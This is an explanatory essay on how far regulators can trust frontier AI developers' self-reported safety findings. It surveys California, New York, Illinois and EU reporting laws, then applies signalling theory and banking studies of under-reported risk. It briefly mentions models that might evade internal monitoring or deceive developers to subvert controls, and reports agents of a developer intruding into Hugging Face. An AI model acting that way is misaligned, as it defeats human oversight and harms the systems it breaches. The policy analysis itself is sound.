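# How far regulators can rely on AI developers' own safety reports

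## What developers report, to whom, and how often

An AI safety report describes the dangers of a company's own AI models. It covers what a model can do, how the company tested it, what safeguards it has against misuse, and what has already gone wrong. Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable systems of their day, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. For some years they published safety reports voluntarily, often as a "system card" alongside a new model. California made such reports a legal duty from 1 January 2026, New York and Illinois will follow in 2027, and the European Union has its own rules.

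The regulators who may have to act on these reports are an emergency services office in California, a financial regulator in New York and a department of the European Commission in Brussels. A regulator has to decide, largely from what the developer has written, whether to leave a model alone, question the developer or bring in the attorney general. The developer knows far more about the model than the regulator does, and usually earns more if the regulator concludes that the model is safe.

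### What the reports contain, and why regulators depend on them

A report centers on tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer's staff, sometimes with outside help, try to find out whether the model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human supervision, or escape the control of the people who run it. That list comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which also covers crimes such as murder or theft where a model acts unsupervised. The developer then compares the results with a threshold, a level of capability at which it thinks the model could pose a catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, each large developer defines its own thresholds.

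Reports also cover safeguards. Some limit what users can get out of a model, and others protect its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and a thief would need to run a copy. Incidents and the risk from internal use are separate matters. A developer may use a new model inside the company before any customer has access, and the model might evade the monitoring meant to keep it in check. Ordinary release reports don't cover this risk because a model used only inside the company has not legally been released.

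Regulators can also learn from sources other than developers' reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance research organisation, says that independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators, as well as developers, brought the incidents of 2026 to public notice. But the model weights, test logs and records of internal use are on the developers' computers. In the United States, the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examines models before release under voluntary agreements with five companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, lists them as Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Access before release under the June 2026 executive order is also voluntary. State officials who receive safety reports have no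 right to such access.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance (an illustrative number) that a developer's new model is above a danger threshold, and the developer then reports that it is below. If the developer would have reported this whether or not it was true, the regulator should still put the chance at 20%. If the developer would never report it falsely and its tests never err, the chance drops to zero. Real reports fall somewhere between these two cases, and working out where takes some theory.

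A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. An assurance that "our experts consider the model safe", with no supporting data, is close to pure cheap talk.

Verifiable disclosure is evidence that a developer can withhold but cannot fake without being caught. A complete set of test logs would qualify if an outside laboratory could use it to rerun the tests. Regulators who receive such evidence worry less about false information than about omissions.

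A developer's reputation is what the regulator believes, based on past reports, about what kind of reporter the developer is. If that reputation is good, the regulator may give some credence even to an assurance without supporting evidence, and the developer could lose that reputation if the assurance turns out to be false.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 is the oldest of the three state laws and the template for the other two. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law targets single incidents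 in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a standing document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds, the safeguards that apply when a model reaches one, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

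A frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need only cover basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include their own summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, so someone could compare it with the published version during that time.

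Every three months, a large developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The developer can choose a different schedule without the Office's consent, as long as the schedule is reasonable and the developer notifies the Office in writing.

Developers report incidents to the same Office within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to report it to the appropriate authority, which may be the police. The form is short and includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether internal use was involved.

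The definition of a "critical safety incident" largely determines which incidents developers must report. It has four branches, three of which require that harm has already happened: a theft of weights or other unauthorised access that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that does the same, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Most near misses fall outside the definition, including the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the software platform Hugging Face, according to California officials cited by GovAI.

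SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer's assurance is therefore not quite cheap talk in the theory's sense, because the state attorney general can sue a large developer for a civil penalty if a falsehood is discovered. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A statement based on a weak test that an honest team believed in would probably be exempt. Discovery is also uncertain, because the Act requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but not the internal-use summaries, and it has no clause letting the Office test a model or demand the data behind a summary.

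### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. The revisions, which she signed on 27 March 2026, made it a different kind of law. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the result as an alignment with California. Much of the wording in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is identical to California's, and the differences mostly favour the regulator.

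Developers report to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which has broad rulemaking and enforcement authority under the Act. A developer needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that it has occurred, even if their internal investigation is unfinished. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contact persons, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's running costs. However, the definition of an incident is almost word for word the same as California's, and the shorter deadline does not apply to events outside that definition.

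Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026. Developers must report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security within the same 72- and 24-hour windows. Unlike California and New York, Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework or undergo an audit until a year later. All three states let developers comply through an equivalent federal standard if the state designates one. Illinois would accept such a standard only if it included audits at least as rigorous as its own.

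### The European Union and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act reaches further than any of the state laws. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) summarises Article 55 as requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act also defines harm more broadly. CSIS points to infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental damage, none of which would count in California unless the casualties or financial losses were very large.

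A Code of Practice sets out the Act's requirements in more detail, and developers can sign it to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security covers a framework, risk assessments and deadlines for reporting incidents, which vary with severity. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before the model reaches the European market. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had powers of enforcement since 2 August 2026. Articles 91 and 92 of the Act allow it to demand documents and to evaluate a model itself, which is more than any American state can do under its frontier AI law. When OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion, the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In GovAI's assessment, the EU regime does not require incidents to be investigated independently, or developers to routinely share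 the lessons with one another.

The United States has no comparable federal statute. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fischer and Presta describe as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

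A federal reporting channel may follow. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. However, no federal statute clearly requires developers to make these reports.

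| Regime | Recipient | Frequency | Power to check | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; the public, for frameworks and release reports | Internal-use summaries every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule; a report at each release; incidents within 15 days or 24 hours | Office reviews incident reports; attorney general can sue; no power in the Act to test models | 1 January 2026 |
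| New York, RAISE Act | Office within the Department of Financial Services; the public | As in California, but the office must agree to any other schedule; incidents within 72 or 24 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Office reviews incident reports; Department can make rules; attorney general can sue | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the public | A report at each release; incidents within 72 or 24 hours; ownership statement every year | Annual independent audit; attorney general can sue | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
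| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office | Model report before release (Code); serious incidents without undue delay | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| White House accord | External auditor and a committee of the developer's board | No schedule in law | External audit, with no legal force | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### How many dealings in a year

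A developer's incentive to protect its reputation depends partly on how often it deals with the same regulator. In the United States, the only such relationship that covers all of 2026 is between large developers and the California Office of Emergency Services, and they have few formal dealings.

On the default schedule, the developer sends four internal-use summaries a year. Incident reports typically add nothing to that total. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, found that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the legal definition. Including the developer's public documents, which the Office can read like anyone else, would add a transparency report for each release and one framework. Assuming, for illustration, four releases in the year, the total would be nine.

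The statute implies four summaries a year, though a developer that had chosen a half-yearly schedule would send two. Outsiders can't easily confirm the number because California exempts the summaries from its public records law. The Office has no duty to reply to a filing. In the running example, the claim that a new model is below the threshold would normally appear in a release report. The developer addresses that report to the public, and the Office gets no special version.

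In 2027, New York will start to receive its own internal-use summaries every three months, much of which will presumably repeat what California gets. A second regulator could then notice an inconsistency, provided the two compare what they receive. Both states permit their offices to pass incident reports to other authorities, and New York also permits this for the internal-use summaries.

### "Trust but verify"

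California's heavy reliance on developers' own reports goes back to September 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill, and commissioned a group of experts to advise on what should replace it. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), appeared in June 2025 and focused on transparency. According to Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report for AI Governance*, the experts also proposed third-party risk assessment, legal protection for outside evaluators, whistleblower protections, and mandatory incident reporting by developers, modelled on healthcare and transport. An analysis for the California State Assembly presented SB 53 as the bill to implement those recommendations, and noted that it prescribed no particular standards for developers' safety plans.

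The fullest defence of the approach is *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November 2026 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It describes an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in measures that do not work, while late rules may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that produces evidence eases the dilemma because later rules can be based on that evidence. Since developers hold much of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a first step and says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

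There is a good argument for letting developers design their own tests, because officials who wrote detailed protocols in 2024 would have had to rewrite them more than once since. SB 53 is weaker on verification, which needs somebody with access and the authority to use it. The legislature removed most of that before the bill passed. A September 2025 analysis by California State Assembly staff lists the changes made to meet opposition, including the removal of independent audits that were to start in 2030. Developers must still disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but one that used none can comply by saying so. Although SB 53 provides for trust in some detail, it leaves verification mainly until after the fact, through whistleblowers, lawsuits and the unredacted originals.

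The Carnegie report discloses that some of its contributors have since joined parties to the arrangement it describes. Michael Chen is now at the California Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is at OpenAI. The report's more favourable judgements of SB 53 are therefore worth checking against the text of the statute, though these moves are no reason to dismiss its argument.

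### What California's November recommendations would change

On 18 November 2026, California's government proposed stronger verification of AI developers' safety claims. The Governor's release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out recommendations from the Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment. State officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

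For readers of safety reports, the reporting and testing rules in California's proposal matter more than the emergency shutdown power. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, report a wider range of incidents, and disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency, reports that the independent testers would need a state licence and would give the state their unredacted findings.

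For the developer whose model is supposedly below the danger threshold, the regulator currently reads the developer's own summary of tests it chose. Under the recommendations, the regulator would also have a complete set of findings from a licensed tester working to state standards, which is much closer to verifiable disclosure. The 20% figure could then rise or fall substantially.

The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and its members could not introduce new bills before 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Unless a bill passes, California's regulator will start 2027 with the 15-day window and with thresholds that the developers set for themselves.

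## Working out what a developer gains from a misleading report

Until a stronger law passes, regulators depend mostly on the developer's own account. The first step in judging a report is therefore to work out what the developer gains if the regulator believes it, which requires no technical knowledge of the model.

### What the developer wins, and what it shares

The most direct gain is time. A developer that reports a model as below the danger threshold can release it now, without the extra safeguards that its own framework requires for more dangerous models. Earlier release brings in revenue sooner and may keep customers from going to a rival. A reassuring report can also help the developer raise investment, and several in a row make it easier to argue that legislators needn't tighten the rules.

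A developer can feel this pressure without being cynical. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes responsible AI development as a collective action problem in which even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices.

A disaster would also hurt the developer, which could lose customers, face lawsuits or go out of business. But the developer would bear only part of the damage, and the size of that part largely determines how closely its interests match the regulator's. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for SB 53's heavier duties, earns $125 million in three months. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model three months earlier is worth $125 million to the developer and the same to society. Suppose also that a disaster would cost society $10 billion, of which the developer would bear $2 billion.

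A regulator that counts the full $10 billion would hold back any model with more than a 1.25% chance of causing the disaster. The developer counts only its own $2 billion, so it would hold a model back only if the chance were above 6.25%. They disagree only about models between those two cutoffs, and the gap between the decisions they want is the developer's bias. Gains that go to the developer alone widen the gap. If a favourable report also added $75 million to what investors would pay for the company, the developer's cutoff would rise to 10% while the regulator's stayed at 1.25%.

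### When every developer says "safe"

In the running example, the regulator puts the chance that a new model is above the danger threshold at 20%. Suppose that a model above the threshold has a 5% chance of causing the disaster and a model below it has almost none. Even if the model is above the threshold, the developer's expected loss from a disaster is $100 million, less than the $125 million it expects to gain from early release, so it wants to release the model either way.

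If the report is cheap talk, the developer will say "below the threshold" whether or not its model is dangerous. If 20 out of 100 such developers have dangerous models, all 100 will send the same report, so the regulator's estimate that any one model is dangerous stays at 20%. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, gives this as a standard case in which communication fails, because the sender always wants the same decision and so no message can carry information.

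The regulator's estimate changes only if some developers with dangerous models admit it. If 10 of the 20 did, 90 reports of "below the threshold" would remain, 10 of them false, and the regulator's estimate after reading one would fall to 11%. If 18 did, it would fall to 2.4%. Both figures assume that the tests never err and that developers with safe models always say so. The regulator therefore has to judge how often a developer with a dangerous model would admit it.

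Even a developer that wants release regardless of the risks can give a regulator reliable information on a question if it gains nothing by favoring one answer over another. Wolitzky describes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and only wants to make a sale. The buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both goods are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. A regulator might likewise ask whether a model is closer to the developer's threshold for cyberattacks or to its threshold for biological weapons. The answer is useful only if the developer does equally well either way. If the regulator plans to test for whichever danger the developer names, the developer has a reason to name the wrong one.

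### How much gets through when interests partly match

A developer that fears the disaster enough will oppose release when the risk is too high, but it will still want the regulator to be somewhat more lenient than the facts justify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a sender with this kind of bias can convey by cheap talk.

In the simplest version of their game, a model's safety is a number between 0 (most dangerous) and 1 (safest), and every value is equally likely. The developer knows the number and the regulator doesn't. After reading the report, the regulator chooses how lenient to be, also on a scale from 0 to 1. It wants leniency to equal safety, and its loss is the square of the difference. The developer wants leniency to equal safety plus its bias, b, and its loss is the square of the gap between leniency and that target.

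Exact reporting fails immediately. If the regulator took reports at face value, a developer with a model at 0.50 and a bias of 0.05 would report 0.55. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.05, the developer would then report 0.60, and so on. An equilibrium is a pattern in which the developer can't do better by reporting differently and the regulator interprets each report correctly. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the scale splits into ranges, and the report conveys only which range the model is in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies errors in one of the original proofs and supplies a correct one, and the theorem stands.

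The ranges follow from one condition. When the regulator learns only the range, its best response is the midpoint. A developer whose model sits exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two reports, so the leniency it wants must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Working this through gives a rule for the boundaries:

next boundary = 2 × current boundary − previous boundary + 4b

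Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width w, N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N ranges fit only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1.

With b = 0.05, the expression comes to 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so at most three ranges can fit. The lowest has a width of (1 − 0.6)/3, or 0.133, and the next two have widths of 0.333 and 0.533, which puts the cut points at 0.133 and 0.467. In effect, the developer can report only "dangerous", "middling" or "safe". The "safe" range covers more than half the scale, so a model at 0.47 gets the same report as one at 0.99.

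Claims of high safety are the vaguest because the developer is always tempted to overstate its safety. A developer just below 0.467, the boundary between "middling" and "safe", would like leniency of about 0.52. Reporting "safe" would get it 0.73 and reporting "middling" would get it 0.30, which are about equally far from what it wants. If "safe" covered a narrower range, say from 0.467 to 0.8, its midpoint would fall to 0.63. The developer would prefer that to 0.30, so it would report "safe". The top range has to be wide enough to remove that temptation, and the same holds at each lower boundary, which is why the ranges widen towards the top. This depends on the developer disliking excessive leniency, which it does only to the extent that it fears the disaster itself.

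In the running example, a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Since every safety score is equally likely, the dangerous models are those that score below 0.2. With a bias of 0.05, the "dangerous" report raises the regulator's estimate to 100% and the "safe" report lowers it to zero. The "middling" report covers scores from 0.133 to 0.467, and a fifth of that range lies below 0.2, so it leaves the estimate at exactly 20%. The table applies the same formulas to other biases.

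| Bias (b) | Most reports the regulator can tell apart | Scores covered by the safest report | Chance of danger after the safest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 11% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 20% |

Once the bias reaches 0.25, the report can't distinguish even two ranges, so it conveys nothing. The number of reports in the table is a maximum. There is also an equilibrium in which the regulator ignores everything a developer writes, so the developer has no reason to write anything informative. Wolitzky notes that with these payoffs both sides prefer the equilibrium that conveys the most information. On average, the developer gains nothing from its bias because the regulator allows for it, and both sides lose from the regulator's uncertainty. A developer with good news therefore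 has a reason to want somebody to check it.

A regulator can't measure b precisely, but it can be suspicious of fine distinctions among reassuring reports when the developer has much to gain. For example, "well below the threshold" may mean only "below the threshold".

A vague report need not contain a false sentence. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes a lie from a statement that is true but not the whole truth. It shows that developers in Crawford and Sobel's game could convey the same information by naming a range that contains their model's true safety level. For example, "Our model's safety is in the upper half" is true of a model at 0.51. A law against false statements can't do much about such vagueness.

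### When lying has a cost

Reports to regulators are seldom pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a loss from lying to the game, and this loss rises more and more steeply the further a report is from the truth. It can come from penalties after a check, the effort of falsifying results, or a dislike of lying. AI developers face all of these to some degree. California's attorney general can sue over a false statement, falsifying results means rerunning or rewriting the tests, and employees who know the real results may object.

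In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost every sender still exaggerates. The regulator expects this and marks every claim down, so on average it isn't fooled. A developer that reported the truth would suffer, because the regulator would mark its report down too and think the model worse than it is.

In Kartik's analysis, developers with dangerous models all inflate their reports, but each sends a different one, so the regulator can work out how safe each model really is. At the safe end of the scale, developers with quite different models all send the highest reports, because nobody can claim more than the maximum. Reports approach the truth when developers have very strong reasons not to lie, but as those reasons become very weak, reports become extremely inflated and many developers say the same thing. Kartik adds that people in laboratory experiments often communicate more than cheap-talk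 theory allows, which fits the idea that many of them dislike lying.

The result depends on the penalty continuing to grow with the size of the lie. Many fines have a maximum, and once a developer faces it, a bigger lie adds nothing to the fine. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) cites work by Caskey on capped penalties, under which the worst cases can all lead to the same report and, under some conditions, only two distinct messages remain.

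Bertomeu's own analysis concerns senders who are penalized for departing from a private standard, such as an internal score, rather than from the facts. SB 53 puts AI developers in much the same position. A developer whose weak test found nothing can report "nothing found" with a clear conscience and, given the law's good-faith exemption, probably without legal penalty. Bertomeu finds that even a small penalty for departing from the private standard can bring communication close to full disclosure, but only through ever more inflated claims, for which the sender is heavily penalized. A safety report with a fixed top grade leaves little room for such inflation.

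Bertomeu also warns that holding senders more strictly to their internal standard can carry that standard's errors into their reports. A regulator's penalties for misreporting test results therefore do little good if the tests are bad. He takes the internal standard as given at the time of reporting, whereas an AI developer can influence its result beforehand by choosing an easier test.

### Admissions against interest

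An admission against interest is a statement that harms the speaker's interests if the listener believes it. A developer makes one when it reports that its new model is above the threshold, if that delays release. Such a report deserves more weight than a reassurance because a developer with a safe model has little reason to make it. Wolitzky gives a similar intuition for Crawford and Sobel's game, that a sender who normally wants to look better than it is should be able to credibly admit to being the worst type. The three-report example shows the same asymmetry, since "dangerous" covers 13% of the scale, compared with 53% for "safe".

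Suppose half of the developers with dangerous models admit it, and 1% of those with safe models wrongly report danger, perhaps out of caution. A report of danger then raises the regulator's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 93%.

But a warning of danger may be in the developer's interest. A model that can break into well-defended computer systems is dangerous, but security firms and armed forces may want to buy it. Rosenstock points out that one public signal can mean different things to workers, competitors, consumers and regulators. An investor may see a warning as an advertisement even if a regulator reads it as an admission. If 20% of developers with safe models issued such warnings to impress customers, the same warning would raise the estimate only to 38%.

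A developer may also warn of danger to support rules that would burden its rivals more than itself. Licences, audits and reporting staff have fixed costs that a large company can spread over more revenue. Banking offers a precedent for this advantage to large companies, though not for the motive. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines a German reform that let banks use their own risk models to set their capital requirements. Compliance was so expensive that only the largest banks took part, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that didn't.

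A warning can serve a developer's interests and still be true. A company can sincerely want a rule that also helps it, and a dangerous capability can be both real and marketable. The regulator should ask what the developer gives up by making the statement. A developer gives up very little by saying "Frontier AI could be catastrophic," which applies to every company. It gives up more by saying "Our safeguard failed in 3 of 10 tests, so we have postponed the release," because it admits a fault in its own product and loses revenue. A private filing about such a fault is stronger evidence than a press release about the model's frightening abilities, because no customer sees the filing. Even then, the regulator should give extra weight only to the admission itself, since a developer could concede a small fault to make the rest of its report look candid.

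### What banks reported when capital was at stake

Theory predicts that reports will be less accurate when the sender has more to gain from misleading the reader. Banks are a good test because regulators have long used banks' own risk estimates to decide how much capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, each bank must hold. A bank that reports less risk can hold less capital, and raising more is especially expensive for a bank that is already short.

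*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines the trading operations of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Each bank reported a "value-at-risk", the daily loss it expected to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A bank that reports accurately should therefore exceed its figure about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days, however risky its trades are, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher figure. If losses exceed the figure more often than that, the bank probably reported too little risk.

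Across 497 quarterly observations, banks averaged 0.54 excesses per quarter, close to what honest reporting would produce. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in the sample), it had 1.17 more excesses in the following quarter. The estimate allows for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit all banks. By a rough calculation, it corresponds to underreporting risk by about 20%. The effect was larger for banks with more trading business and for those whose shares had recently fallen. The reports were least reliable when regulators most needed them. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the same fall in capital went with 4.35 more excesses.

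A bank short of capital might have more excesses because its risk model is worse, not because it is misreporting. Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules to separate the two explanations. A bank with five or more excesses in a year faces closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements, so a bank just below that number has a strong reason to report cautiously, while one that already expects to cross it has less reason to. Banks that expected to cross the threshold had an average of 2.38 excesses in the next quarter, against 0.28 for those that still expected to stay below it. This gap proves little by itself, because a bank with a poor model would have many excesses both before and after crossing. The better evidence is that the link between low capital and excesses was stronger among banks past the threshold, and that this difference grew when the comparison included only banks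 close to it. However, only 24 observations fell in the group just past the threshold, so this result is much less certain than the main finding.

The German study has a cleaner comparison. Of 1,603 banks, 45 chose to use their own models for the capital rules introduced in 2007. Supervisors had to approve the models, and banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. For several years, two banks could therefore estimate the same firm's chance of defaulting within a year when only one of the estimates affected a bank's capital requirement. For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements.

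The lower estimates were wrong. In every year from 2008 to 2012, firms whose loans were under the new system defaulted more often than the banks had estimated. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. In a smaller sample, the banks charged an estimated average of 8.8% interest on these loans, against 7.9% on loans still under the old system, which suggests that they knew about the risk. In a different setting, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower and found that those with less capital reported lower risk.

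Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of outright fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate of its risk did not change significantly. Banks underestimated the risk more for loans made after the reform than for those made just before it. Their models seem to have become less accurate because their incentives changed, without anyone needing to alter a number. An AI developer's safety reports could become less accurate in the same way, if the developer kept the tests that gave convenient results and dropped the others.

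### How far the comparison with AI holds

The banking studies support the general claim that high stakes distort self-reported risk, even among closely supervised companies. They don't show how large the distortion is in AI, so a regulator shouldn't use them to discount a developer's safety claims by 20% or 29%.

The biggest difference between banks and AI developers is that banks' predictions can be checked quickly. Trading losses are known daily and loan defaults within a year, so researchers can count the errors. If a developer wrongly reports that a model is below a catastrophic threshold, a catastrophe may not follow for years, or ever. AI reports could therefore be more distorted than banks' reports without researchers being able to detect it from outcomes.

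Banks also gain directly from a low risk estimate, because a formula uses it to set the capital they need. California has no such formula for AI, so a developer's gain depends on its own framework, its release plans and investors' reactions, and may be smaller or less certain. But German supervisors approved each bank's model beforehand and banks had to validate it every year, while California officials approve neither a developer's tests nor its thresholds. Behn and colleagues found that the gap between capital requirements and actual losses was larger where banks had more discretion, which is a reason to expect the problem to be worse in AI.

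AI developers also don't normally report on the same model, as two banks do on the same borrower, so regulators have no ready second estimate to compare. They can still use two ideas from these studies. First, a developer's report deserves more doubt when the developer is short of money or racing a rival. Second, a developer's own precautions can give reason to doubt its report, just as the German banks' interest rates gave reason to doubt their risk estimates. For example, a regulator should ask why a developer that calls a model harmless keeps most of its own staff from using it.

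## Reading what a report leaves out

A developer can conceal a bad test result without lying, by leaving it out of the report. But the omission can itself be evidence, and how strong that evidence is depends on the reasons an honest developer might have for the same omission.

### Why silence should be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Both papers find that if buyers are suspicious enough, sellers will reveal almost everything, even if no law requires it.

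Suppose every developer has a score from a reliable test, on the earlier safety scale from 0 to 1, and the regulator knows that they all have scores and can publish them for free. If no developer published, the regulator would assume that each model had the average score of 0.50, so every developer above 0.50 would gain by publishing. Once they publish, the average among the silent developers is 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.50 publish too. The average among the rest falls to 0.125, and the process continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unraveling. In the running example, silence would raise the regulator's estimate that the model is dangerous from 20% to nearly 100%.

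Buyers in actual markets don't fully account for what sellers leave out. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on food labels, in which makers of healthier products tended to volunteer nutritional information and makers of less healthy ones often didn't. Demand shifted when labels became compulsory, so shoppers had evidently not fully inferred from a missing label that a product was less healthy.

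Voluntary AI documentation has similar gaps. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, a short document describing the model, but only 376 cards had any fields specifically about safety. Many safety sections gave a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how anyone had tested it. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how thorough its card was, so users don't seem to avoid models with sparse cards. The sample includes many small models that frontier AI laws don't cover, and the researchers measured thoroughness by counting keywords, so the figures are weak evidence about the largest developers.

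### When the developer may have no result

Unraveling depends on the regulator knowing that the developer has something to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) removed that assumption. In its model, outsiders can't tell whether a company has received information, so a company with bad news can pass for one with no news.

Suppose 75 of 100 developers have a test result. The other 25 don't, perhaps because the test broke down or they ran out of time, and they can't prove that they have no result. As before, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the regulator judges each silent developer by the average safety of all silent developers.

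A developer with a result will publish it if the score is above that average and withhold it if the score is below. The cut-off, c, must therefore equal the average safety of the silent group. If q is the chance that a developer has a result, the silent group consists of a share 1 − q with no result, whose average safety is 1/2, and a share qc with a hidden result, whose average is c/2. Setting the average of the whole group equal to c and rearranging gives:

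(1 − q)(1 − 2c) = qc²

With q at 75%, this becomes 3c² + 2c − 1 = 0, so c = 1/3, and developers withhold every result below one third. Of the 75 developers with results, 25 withhold them, so the regulator sees 50 silent developers. The 25 hiding results have scores that average 0.167, and the 25 without results average 0.50, so the whole group averages 0.333, as the rule requires.

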